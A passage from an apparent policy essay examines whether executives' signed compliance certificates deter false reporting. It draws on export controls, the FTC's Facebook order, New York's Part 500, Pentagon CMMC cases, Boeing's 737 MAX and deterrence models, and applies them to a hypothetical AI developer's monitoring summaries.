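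The gap is not a count of violations, because many of these workers never touched controlled technology and the need for a licence depends heavily on nationality. One unnamed country accounted for 78% of the visas but only 14% of the people with licences. The real number of offenders could have been close to 14 companies or far higher. Commerce screened about 54,000 overseas visa applications in 2001 but only 150 in 2009. Officials told GAO that following up specific leads produced better investigations, but gave it no documents to support this.

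Even an honest employer could struggle to work out what the rule required. Commerce counted information as "use" technology only if it was enough for someone to install, operate, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish a machine, so a foreign researcher who learned only to operate the machine had not received "use" technology. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 deemed-export licences after asking Commerce for advice. Commerce spent 17 months processing them, then told the agency orally that it didn't need to apply for any more. It is hard for an executive to vouch for compliance if the regulator is unsure what the rule covers.

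### The employer's certificate on Form I-129

Commerce, Justice Department and other officials told GAO that they had won few penalties partly because willful violations of the rule were hard to prove. The immigration service made willfulness somewhat easier to prove by adding a certification to Form I-129, the petition an employer files to bring in a foreign worker. Employers have had to complete this certification, Part 6 of the form, since February 20, 2011. Carnegie Mellon University's *H-1B Visa Reviews* calls it an "attestation".

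Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Deemed Exports* explains that in Part 6 of the petition, the employer certifies that it has reviewed both sets of export rules. It also certifies either that it doesn't need a licence to share the technology with the worker, or that it does and will keep her away from the technology until it has one. Someone signs the petition for the employer under penalty of perjury.

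The statement that the company had reviewed the export rules could matter most to a prosecutor. If Larkfield's personnel manager ticked the "no licence" box when nobody at the company had reviewed the rules, the certificate would be false when she signed it, even if nobody intended an illegal export. Commerce told GAO that a certificate would rarely be enough to prove willful intent but could support a charge of making a false statement.

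There is some evidence that the form changed what companies did before signing. For *Export's human touch*, Gillis interviewed export managers soon after the form took effect. Dennis Farrell of the chip company Analog Devices called the form "a godsend" because it "finally brings the human resources department to the table". Kevin Wolf, then a senior Commerce official, said that many people in personnel and immigration work hadn't known about their export duties. Gillis interviewed only a few people, and export managers naturally liked a form that gave them more influence over their colleagues. Still, Farrell was describing a change in his own company, and that change didn't depend on anyone being prosecuted.

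Officials were slower to use the answers. When the government approved the form, the immigration service had no way to track employers' answers to Part 6 electronically. According to an early question-and-answer sheet from AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, the two agencies were still discussing whether Commerce would receive the answers. BIS planned to use the data to follow up leads and choose sites to visit. GAO later found that Commerce had begun to include immigration data in its screening, but without first assessing where the risk was greatest. GAO's count of penalties ends before the certificate existed, so it can't show whether Part 6 led to more cases.

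The certificate also misses some workers. Part 6 covers only four visa categories, including the H-1B for skilled workers, according to excerpts from the form published by Baker Donelson. Upadhyay warns that companies face the same export risk with foreign students on work placements, for whom employers don't complete Part 6. An employee may also move to a more sensitive project after her employer files the petition. Section 764.2(g) arguably obliges the employer to correct its answer at that point, but a correction depends on someone remembering the original answer.

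The government decides who gets a work visa, so Commerce officials can compare the names of visa holders with the names on export licences and ask a company about anyone who seems to be missing. No state agency has a comparable list of Larkfield's agents.

### Penalties, and the discount for owning up

Anyone who willfully breaks the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. In civil cases, BIS doesn't have to prove intent, and the maximum fine in 2025 was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from exporting controlled goods and could hurt a chip company that sells mostly abroad more than any fine.

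Actual penalties vary widely. In October 2024 a court sentenced Iddris Ibrahim, who had filed false export documents for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation, to six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over equipment that reached a restricted Chinese company, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). BIS describes that amount as the legal maximum.

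Most of the rise in BIS's civil penalties, from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, came from a single $95 million settlement with the design-software company Cadence. Without that settlement, the total would have risen by about $3 million, although BIS presents the full increase as a sign of much stronger enforcement.

A company can reduce its penalty by reporting its own violation before the government finds out. BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the maximum starting figure for a company that makes a valid voluntary self-disclosure. For a serious violation, the company first sends a short notice and then has 180 days to provide a full account. It can report minor errors together once a quarter. BIS may also impose a heavier penalty if a company deliberately hides a significant violation.

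The disclosure counts only if the firm's senior management knew about it and authorised it. The compliance staff therefore have to report the problem to them to earn the discount, and an executive who then decides against disclosure can't easily claim later that nobody told her. But disclosure doesn't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so an executive who was personally involved may be reluctant to authorise it.

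Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, reported 19 alleged violations from 2017 to 2024 and settled for $1 million in February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). That is about $53,000 per violation. Comparing this with the Applied Materials case doesn't show how much Teledyne FLIR saved by coming forward, because the goods, their value and the seriousness of the conduct all differed.

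The state AI laws don't set out a similar discount for a developer that corrects its own summary. If they did, Larkfield's lawyers could argue for telling California about the twelve agents as soon as they learned of them. But the BIS discount is available only if the company reports before an agency has learned much the same thing from another source and opened an inquiry. An exporter has to consider that a customs officer, a visiting official or an unhappy customer might tell the agency first, while Larkfield would mostly have to worry about its own employees doing so.

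## What happened when executives certified privacy, cybersecurity and aircraft safety?

Companies have had to pay over inaccurate cybersecurity certifications, usually after a data breach or an employee's complaint exposed the problem. The people who signed them have mostly not been punished. The Federal Trade Commission has accused Facebook of breaking a privacy order whose compliance its chief executive must certify, but it has not publicly accused him of signing a false certification. Boeing's chief executive didn't have to certify the safety of the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted the only employee tried over the plane.

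### What Mark Zuckerberg signs

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered Facebook not to mislead users about who could see their data and to get outside assessments of its privacy programme. The assessments didn't help much. An app collected data on up to 87 million users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, yet the accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

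Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to sign a certificate every quarter and a broader one every year. The quarterly certificate states first that Facebook has a privacy programme that complies "in all material respects" with the order, and second that the company knows of no material noncompliance that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC. An executive who discovers a failure can therefore still sign the second statement honestly, as long as she has reported it.

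The order also requires Zuckerberg to base his quarterly certificate "solely" on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, summaries of the company's privacy reviews, and any material issues in its reports of data misuse. This protects him if a manager's sub-certification deceives him, but he would break the order by signing without reading the summaries. The list doesn't include the outside assessor's report. If Zuckerberg has read that report, its contents are presumably part of his personal knowledge, but the certification clause doesn't require him to read it.

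Facebook must swear to some of its other filings under penalty of perjury, but the order doesn't require an oath for these certificates. A knowing lie in a certificate could still break the general federal law on false statements. The commissioners who approved the settlement wrote that false certificates would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties (FTC 2019). The settlement also released Facebook's officers and directors from claims that they had broken the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. The FTC therefore gave up any such case against Zuckerberg for conduct before that date, in exchange for a somewhat better chance of bringing one over later conduct.

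### The assessor who could not take management's word

The 2019 order sets stricter rules for the outside assessor than for the executives. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice, and Facebook can remove the assessor only if a committee of independent directors agrees. The assessor reviews the first six months of the privacy programme and then every two-year period for 20 years. It may not base its findings primarily on "assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management, and it must sign a statement confirming this. It must also list the documents it read, the tests it ran and the people it interviewed, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.

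The FTC can check the assessor's work by asking for the working papers, which the assessor may not withhold as confidential. It can also demand sworn reports, documents and depositions from Facebook. Facebook must keep any document it prepares that would "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. If an engineer warned in a memo that a safeguard didn't work, that memo could later help show what an executive knew when he signed the certification.

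Facebook picked the consulting firm Protiviti. In its first report, in July 2021, Protiviti found that the main parts of an effective privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was needed. It listed gaps in areas including how Facebook assessed privacy risks and supervised outside app developers. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, relied heavily on that report to argue that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to set up an effective programme.

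The FTC (2023) also alleged that Facebook had misled users by promising in 2018 to stop giving apps access to the data of people who had not used them for 90 days, when in some cases the access continued until mid-2020. It alleged that Facebook had misled parents too, by telling them that children on Messenger Kids could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

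Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) replied that the coding errors were years old and that weaknesses were to be expected in such a large new programme. In its formal answer, Meta (2024) said that it had itself disclosed the errors to the FTC and had since dealt with almost all of the assessor's points. It also argued that the order required a "comprehensive" privacy programme with certain listed parts, and that Protiviti had found the programme "appropriately comprehensive". The FTC was instead judging whether it was "effective".

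### Why the accusation did not test the certificate

The conduct in the FTC's public allegations came before any certificate that Zuckerberg had to sign. Facebook had to provide its first quarterly certificate only after the order had been in effect for a year. On that timetable, the certificate covered July to September 2021 and was due by mid-November. Protiviti's six-month review had ended that April, and Facebook had fixed the Messenger Kids errors by July 2019 and stopped sharing data with the unused apps by mid-2020. In the public version of its allegations, which has many passages blacked out, the FTC does not accuse any officer of false certification.

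Even if the gaps continued into the autumn of 2021, a prosecutor would have struggled to show that the first certificate was false. Facebook had already sent the assessor's report to the FTC, so it could argue that it had disclosed every problem the report described. If that argument succeeded, the prosecutor could challenge only the statement about compliance in all material respects. Meta and the FTC still disagree about what the order required, and an executive who sincerely accepted his lawyers' reading of it would not have been lying.

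Whether Meta broke the order is also unsettled. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. A trial judge held that the court had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court ruled in May 2025 that it did (MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025)). In April 2026, nearly five years after the assessor's first report, the government asked the trial court to reject a renewed motion from Meta (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)).

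The FTC's proposed remedy relied on the assessor's signature rather than Zuckerberg's. It would stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. Meta objected that this was unworkable and went well beyond the original deal.

### New York lets companies admit they fell short

The New York Department of Financial Services, which will receive internal-use summaries under the RAISE Act, has collected yearly cybersecurity certificates since 2018. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. The regulation's requirements include multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password.

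Companies originally sent the certificate without supporting documents, but had to keep their records for five years in case the department wanted to examine them (JD Supra). Neither the chief executive nor the head of security had to sign (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company could not certify if it had found any noncompliance during the year, however minor and however quickly fixed (JD Supra, *Are You Ready for It?*). For example, a bank that discovered in March that one contractor had been logging in without a second proof of identity could not truthfully certify for that year, even if it fixed the problem the same day. But if it filed nothing, it would break the filing rule. This standard probably encouraged some companies to treat the certificate as a formality.

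The department changed this in 2023. Since April 2024, a company has had to file either a certificate of material compliance or an acknowledgement of noncompliance. In the acknowledgement, the company lists each section of Part 500 with which it did not materially comply, describes how serious the problem was, and says when it fixed or will fix it. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever document the company files.

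Requiring both signatures makes sense because the security chief is likely to know about a missing control and the chief executive can pay to add it. If the security chief won't certify compliance, the chief executive has to fix the problem, sign an acknowledgement of noncompliance or replace the security chief with someone who will certify. Arms-export rules protect an empowered official who refuses to sign, but Part 500 has no similar protection for the security chief.

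The acknowledgement is probably the feature of Part 500 most worth copying for AI. Larkfield could have used it to report the twelve agents and the date their logs would reach the monitoring system. But a company that files one admits a violation to the agency that can fine it. The department may consider cooperation when it sets a penalty, but Part 500 offers no fixed discount of the kind exporters get for reporting their own violations.

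### Fines for wrong cybersecurity certificates

The department has penalised several companies whose certificates were wrong. National Securities, a brokerage, agreed to pay $3 million in April 2021 after certifying compliance for 2019 even though it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Carnival, a cruise company licensed to sell insurance, agreed to pay $5 million in June 2022, and the vision insurer EyeMed agreed to pay $4.5 million that October. All three had suffered data breaches, and investigators looking into the breaches also found that the certificates were improper.

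Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid more, $30 million, in August 2022. Its case began with a routine examination by the department, so regulators do not always have to wait for a breach to catch a wrong certificate. However, most of the department's criticism concerned weak anti-money-laundering controls and poor cybersecurity. In all four settlements, the department penalized the certificate and the underlying failures together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the penalty was for the certificate.

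The companies paid these penalties, and none of the four settlements penalised the person who had certified. The settlements also predate the 2023 amendments, so they are poor evidence of what would happen now to a chief executive who signed a false certificate. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that the signer could be personally liable.

### Pentagon suppliers and employees who sue

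The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme applies to companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. It came into force on November 10, 2025, and the Pentagon is introducing it in four phases over three years. Depending on the contract, a supplier assesses its own systems, hires an outside assessor or is assessed by the government. At every CMMC level, someone must affirm each year that the supplier still complies, and the same rule applies to subcontractors (Federal Register).

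The "affirming official" who signs is a senior employee responsible for compliance. According to Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says*, the official attests that the company's information systems "are compliant" with the programme's requirements. The statement omits the words "to my knowledge", which protect executives who sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. It warns of civil liability under the False Claims Act and of prosecution under the federal false-statements law, which still requires a knowing lie.

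The False Claims Act is the more practical threat to the company. It lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money. An employee or other insider can file the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery (Holland & Knight, 2021), usually 15% to 30%.

Before CMMC, defence suppliers scored themselves against 110 security requirements on a scale from -203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was -142. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the insider who had filed the case received $851,000, about 18%.

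Two other cases from 2025 also began with insiders. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million over allegations about an internal system used for defence work. A former engineering director received about $1.5 million of that. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 after two former members of the university's cybersecurity team accused it of, among other things, reporting a score for a nonexistent computer system. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

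Chopra (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, counts seven cybersecurity fraud settlements by the Justice Department in 2025, including its first action against a subcontractor. Singh (2026), writing for a firm that sells compliance services, counts nine settlements worth $52 million in fiscal year 2025, five of them begun by insiders. The counts may differ because they cover different periods. Singh also claims that companies score themselves about 100 points higher than outside assessors do. That would be a huge error on a 313-point scale, but the firm sells help with these assessments and has an interest in making the problem look serious.

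Most of these settlements concern contracts and scores from before CMMC, whose yearly affirmation is too new to have led to many cases. Companies again paid nearly all of the money. Criminal charges against individuals are rarer, though in December 2025 prosecutors charged Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a federal contractor, with deceiving auditors and officials about the security of a cloud platform.

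The reward would not automatically apply to AI developers' reports. Larkfield doesn't ask California for money when it sends its internal-use summary, so a false statement in it is not a claim for payment. An engineer could sue under the False Claims Act if Larkfield sold its models to the Pentagon and misreported the security of the systems it used for that contract. She would have no similar case if it misreported its twelve agents only to a state safety office, and a legislature would have to create a separate reward.

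### The software form that agencies no longer have to collect

In 2020 hackers, probably working for Russian intelligence, broke into several federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on software security. His administration later told agencies to obtain signed statements from software makers that they followed certain secure development practices (Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026)). These practices included keeping the machines used to build software separate and checking code for known weaknesses. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the statement.

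The White House approved the form in March 2024, and agencies began to collect it for critical software that June. The government built an online repository for the forms but did not routinely test whether the statements in them were true. In January 2025, just before he left office, President Biden ordered changes that would have required software makers to send supporting evidence. The government's cybersecurity agency would have checked a sample of the statements, and officials could have referred any that failed the check to the attorney general. President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025, before they took effect.

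On January 23, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget ended the software attestation requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that favoured compliance over real investment in security, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. He also objected that the policy ignored insecure hardware and discouraged agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may still ask for the form, but Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for software companies because each agency can now make different demands (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

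Vought was right that the form was unproven, although the administration had itself cancelled the plan that might have tested it. The complaint about the burden is less convincing. Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode and might have been expected to welcome the change, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the form especially burdensome. His reason was that a company with a mature security programme would produce most of the evidence anyway. His main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance.

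### Who certified the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide, on its behalf, whether particular parts of the design meet its rules. At Boeing, the company pays the employees who do this work. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure in the role.

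Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 its engineers extended the system to lower speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know about the extension, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

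Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, had dealt with those officials. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS behave unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud in October 2021. They argued that he had kept quiet after learning of the extension so that airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not properly informed him about it and that the company had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

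Forkner's case shows how hard it is to prove a lie when several teams each know part of the facts. It did not test an officer certificate, because he was not an executive and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Boeing had already admitted, in a $2.5 billion settlement in January 2021, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, so the government got an admission from the company over conduct for which it couldn't convict the individual. A company may settle to limit the damage to its business, while a person facing prison has a strong reason to go to trial.

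### Should Boeing's chief executive have signed?

After the 737 MAX crashes, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese proposed in The Regulatory Review that the chief executives of aircraft manufacturers should personally certify their aircraft's safety and their companies' internal safety controls. Only lower-level engineers and managers had taken part in certifying the 737 MAX. Blazer and Coglianese argued that prosecuting such employees would do nothing to change top executives' incentives. Lawsuits by victims' families would come only after an accident, and the chief executive would not pay the damages.

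They expected critics to say that a chief executive can't review hundreds of technical tests. They answered that she can't check every entry in the accounts either, but signs them anyway, relying on the people and controls beneath her. The comparison is fair because the FAA's detailed aircraft design standards give her staff something definite to check against.

Whether a signed certification would have prevented the crashes depends on its wording. If the chief executive had certified only that the 737 MAX was safe, the same engineers would have told him it was, and he might well have believed them. If he had instead certified that Boeing had reported every change to the flight-control software to the FAA officials who set pilot training, someone would have had to compare the engineers' list of changes with Boeing's letters to the FAA. That person could have found the MCAS extension in 2016,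 before the aircraft carried any passengers.

In September 2022 Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive until 2019, agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first crash. Boeing paid $200 million, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The charges concerned his public reassurances, not a certificate, and the SEC alleged negligence, so it didn't have to prove that he had lied. Muilenburg had left Boeing with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits, so the $1 million penalty looks like a modest deterrent.

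### Which certificates did anyone test?

| Statement | Who signs or affirms | What led officials to question it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's privacy certificates | Zuckerberg and compliance officers | No public challenge to a certificate | Nobody |
| Part 500 certificates | Since 2024, the highest-ranking executive and security chief | Data breaches and a routine examination | Companies |
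| Pentagon suppliers' security scores | Since November 2025, an affirming official | Mostly lawsuits by insiders | Companies |
| Secure-software form | Chief executive or authorised employee | No routine check | Nobody publicly; the government ended the requirement |

The signer's seniority doesn't explain which statements officials tested. Nobody has publicly challenged Zuckerberg's certificates, although he is about as senior as a signer can be, while MORSECORP paid $4.6 million over a score it reported before the Pentagon required an affirming official. Someone outside MORSECORP's management had evidence against the score and stood to gain financially from using it. In New York, breaches brought in investigators who could demand records, and examiners could come without a breach. The software form had neither of these checks, since customers rarely see how a company builds its software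 and the government had no routine way to find out.

It also mattered whether the certified statement was clearly true or false. A security score of 104 is wrong if the correct score is -142, and a company either uses multi-factor authentication for a particular system or it doesn't. But lawyers can argue for years, as Meta's have, over whether a privacy programme complies in all material respects.

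The reported score still mattered in MORSECORP's case, even though the evidence against it came from elsewhere. Investigators could compare the score with another number and ask why the company had waited almost a year to correct it. Without a reported score, the government would have had to argue mainly about whether the company's security was good enough for its contracts.

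## When does the risk of punishment make a signed report believable?

A signed report is believable if the officer would usually know if it were false, and would probably refuse to sign it if she knew. Long prison terms do little to make reports believable when lies are unlikely to be discovered, and they can even make an officer more inclined to avoid asking questions. In a Norwegian experiment on environmental self-reporting, inspectors found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, but only 30% of similar companies reported any when they checked themselves.

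### The officer's calculation

Suppose Larkfield's head of research knows about the twelve unmonitored agents and has to decide whether to sign a summary stating that the company monitors them all. If she cares only about her own gains and losses, she gains by lying when

B > d × k × L

B is the officer's private gain from lying, such as a bonus for finishing the next model on time. The chance that someone discovers the falsehood is d, and k is the chance that a prosecutor or regulator can then prove she knew about it. L is her personal loss if they prove it, including the value she puts on staying out of prison. All inputs here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI developer.

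Let L be $20 million. If d is 0.1 and k is 0.2, then out of 100 officers who tell this lie, ten are found out and two are punished. The expected loss is 2% of $20 million, or $0.4 million. If d and k are both 0.5, the expected loss is 25% of $20 million, or $5 million. An officer who stood to gain $1 million would lie in the first case and tell the truth in the second, even though the punishment is the same in both.

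To raise the expected loss to $5 million by increasing the punishment alone, with d at 0.1 and k at 0.2, a legislature would have to make L $250 million, and few people have that much to lose. If discovery stays rare, with d at 0.1, even certain proof of knowledge would raise the expected loss to only $2 million.

Discovery can hurt an officer even if nobody proves what she knew. If the board would dismiss her over a false report, and this would cost her $3 million, a 10% chance of discovery adds $0.3 million to her expected loss, raising it from $0.4 million to $0.7 million in the weaker case. People also misjudge these odds. An officer who wrongly thinks nobody will ever look at the logs will act as if d, the chance of discovery, were zero.

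### Who bears the loss

A company or its insurer may agree to pay some of an officer's costs, which reduces L. Suppose $12 million of the $20 million is legal fees, damages and fines, and the other $8 million is the value she puts on her career and freedom. If others pay three-quarters of the $12 million, she pays the remaining $3 million and L falls to $11 million. Her expected loss drops from $0.4 million to $0.22 million in the weaker case, and from $5 million to $2.75 million in the stronger one.

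Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, generally lets a company indemnify an officer (reimburse her costs and penalties) only if she acted in good faith. Insurance for directors and officers usually excludes deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a court's final judgment, and the insurer pays for her lawyers until then. If she settles without admitting anything, the exclusion may never apply.

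There is still a good case for covering honest officers' legal costs. An officer who checked the logs carefully but signed a report that turned out to be wrong could spend millions of dollars defending herself, and sensible people might refuse the job if they had to bear that risk. A legislature could let companies pay legal fees but forbid them to reimburse a penalty for a knowing lie, which would preserve most of the deterrent against lying.

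The penalty on the company itself is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Alphabet took in roughly every 90 seconds in 2024, when its revenue was about $350 billion. The $24 million that Larkfield could owe three states for a year of false summaries equals about 36 minutes of that revenue.

A company also has to discount the penalty by the chance of discovery. If d is 0.1, the expected penalty for one false summary in California is at most $100,000, even if the attorney general wins every case. That sum would hardly matter to Larkfield if moving the twelve agents onto monitored machines would delay its next model by a week. Lost customers and shareholder lawsuits could cost it far more, but mostly if someone discovers the lie.

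### Does the act of signing make people honest?

The officer's calculation leaves out conscience. Many people dislike lying even when nobody could catch them, and signing might remind them of that dislike. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance records. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

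*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) contradicted this finding. Its six studies, with 5,794 participants in total, found no benefit from signing first. The team included all five of the original researchers, and the last study repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people.

They also found a problem in the insurance data. Drivers who signed at the bottom had an average earlier odometer reading of about 75,000 miles, compared with about 60,000 for those who signed at the top. Random assignment should have produced similar averages. The researchers who run the blog Data Colada later published evidence that someone had fabricated data in this experiment. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). Data Colada's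 later post *Clusterfake* also challenged the first laboratory experiment.

These failures concern where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing at all. In one of their studies, people reported the total of two rolls of a twelve-sided die, and higher totals earned them more lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and those who didn't reported 14.48, so both groups cheated a little, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

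Some laboratory experiments have found that an explicit promise to be honest reduces cheating. But participants typically play for small sums and risk no punishment, so the results are a poor guide to how an executive with legal advice and a large bonus at stake would behave. A state should not expect a signature requirement to make reports much more honest if signers lose nothing by lying.

### What an official can infer from a signature

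The official who reads the certificate doesn't know whether the officer lied, but can estimate how often a signed report is true. Suppose 80 of 100 developers comply with their frameworks and all 80 sign. Of the 20 that don't comply, a fraction f sign anyway. The official's belief that a developer complies, after seeing a signature, should then be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2f)

If every non-compliant developer signs, f is 1 and the result is 80%, which was the starting point, so the official has learned nothing. If only one in ten of them signs, f is 0.1 and the official sees 82 signatures, of which 80 are true, so the result is about 98%. The official can also use the 18 missing signatures to decide where to send inspectors.

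The share of non-compliant developers that sign, f, depends on how many of their officers would gain by lying. Suppose the officers' private gains from lying are spread evenly between zero and $4 million. An expected loss of $0.4 million deters only a tenth of them, so f is 0.9 and a signature raises the official's belief that the developer complied from 80% to 82%. The expected loss would have to be $3.6 million to bring f down to 0.1.

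So far, we have assumed that every officer knows whether her company complied. Now suppose that in half of the 20 non-compliant companies, the officer doesn't know about the problem. Those ten officers sign sincerely. If one of the other ten lies, the official sees 91 signed reports, of which 80 are true, so the share that are true falls from 98% to about 88%. If nobody lied, it would be about 89%. The threat of punishment can't raise it further unless it also makes officers find out more.

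| Share of informed officers at non-compliant companies who sign anyway | Belief after a signature if every officer knows | If half don't know | If nine in ten don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 89% | 84% | 81% |
| One in ten | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| None | 100% | 89% | 82% |

How believable a signed report is also depends on how many developers comply. If only 20% did, a signature would raise the official's belief that a developer had complied to about 71%, with f at 0.1 and every officer informed. State officials don't know the true share, and they can't learn it from a group of companies that all sign.

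Fear of liability could also stop honest officers from signing. If one in ten officers at compliant companies refused, a signed report would still have a 97% chance of coming from a compliant company, about the same as before. But 8 of the 26 unsigned reports would now come from compliant companies, and inspectors would waste time on them.

### When owning up costs less than hiding

A company might also report its own violations if the penalty for doing so is low enough. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard analysis. In its model, a violator that keeps quiet faces an inspection with probability p and then a penalty s, so its expected penalty is p × s. A violator that comes forward pays a smaller penalty, r, and avoids the inspection. It will report if r is no more than p × s.

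An authority that inspects one company in ten and fines violators $1 million could charge companies that report themselves $100,000. Breaking the rule would cost the same on average, so the lower charge wouldn't tempt more companies to break it. But the authority would no longer have to inspect the companies that report. If 20 out of 100 companies violate the rule and all of them report it, the authority inspects one in ten of the remaining 80, which takes eight inspections instead of ten. A company that dislikes risk also benefits, because it pays a known sum instead of risking a $1 million fine.

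Kaplow and Shavell also considered prison for violators who stay silent. This threat lets the authority inspect less often and still deter the same number of violations. If it works perfectly, every violator confesses and nobody goes to prison. But if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, everyone they imprison is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed. Real violators don't calculate so precisely, but the result is a reason for caution about very harsh penalties where the evidence is ambiguous.

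The state AI laws do not follow this advice. Larkfield broke its framework by leaving twelve agents unmonitored. If it admits the breach, it could owe $1 million in California. If it hides the breach in its summary and is caught, it could owe $2 million, because the false statement is a second violation. But if the chance of discovery is 10%, and the attorney general always seeks the maximum and wins, the expected penalty for hiding the breach is only $200,000, a fifth of the penalty for admitting it.

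The attorney general could change this by promising to seek no more than $200,000 for a breach that a developer reports itself. Halving the penalty, roughly the discount exporters can get, would not be enough. Larkfield would still pay $500,000 if it reported the breach, so reporting would save it money only if the chance of discovery were at least 25%.

An officer who is personally liable might insist on telling the truth even when a lie would save the company money. Larkfield's shareholders bear the loss if the company admits the breach, but the head of research may be punished herself if she signs a lie. Suppose a delay would cost Larkfield $50 million but cost her only a $1 million bonus. An expected loss of $5 million from signing a lie would then deter her but not the company. Larkfield could respond by offering her a $6 million bonus for finishing on time, so a regulator should care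 how a developer pays the people who sign.

Kaplow and Shavell suggested several reasons why many violators still don't report themselves. Authorities often reduce the penalty too little for those who do, and some violators know they are unlikely to be caught. Others don't realise they have broken a rule. For example, a company may not know that one of its chemicals is on a list of toxic substances.

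They also pointed out that a confession saves the most work when the authority already knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit. Police can stop searching for a burglar once he confesses. A state agency that receives internal-use summaries usually doesn't already know of a harm. If Larkfield admits that it failed to monitor twelve agents, the agency learns nothing about what a rival developer has done.

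### Why it can pay not to know

If the head of research has never heard of the twelve agents, k is zero in the officer's calculation, so her expected loss is zero no matter how large L is.

Tougher punishment can make this ignorance more valuable. Suppose her bonus is worth $1 million and her expected loss from a knowing lie is $0.4 million. Learning about the agents then costs her at most $0.4 million, because she could still lie and keep the bonus. If the expected loss rises to $5 million, she would tell the truth and lose the whole $1 million. She now has a stronger reason not to ask, unless she must also vouch for her inquiries in the certificate or the law punishes recklessness.

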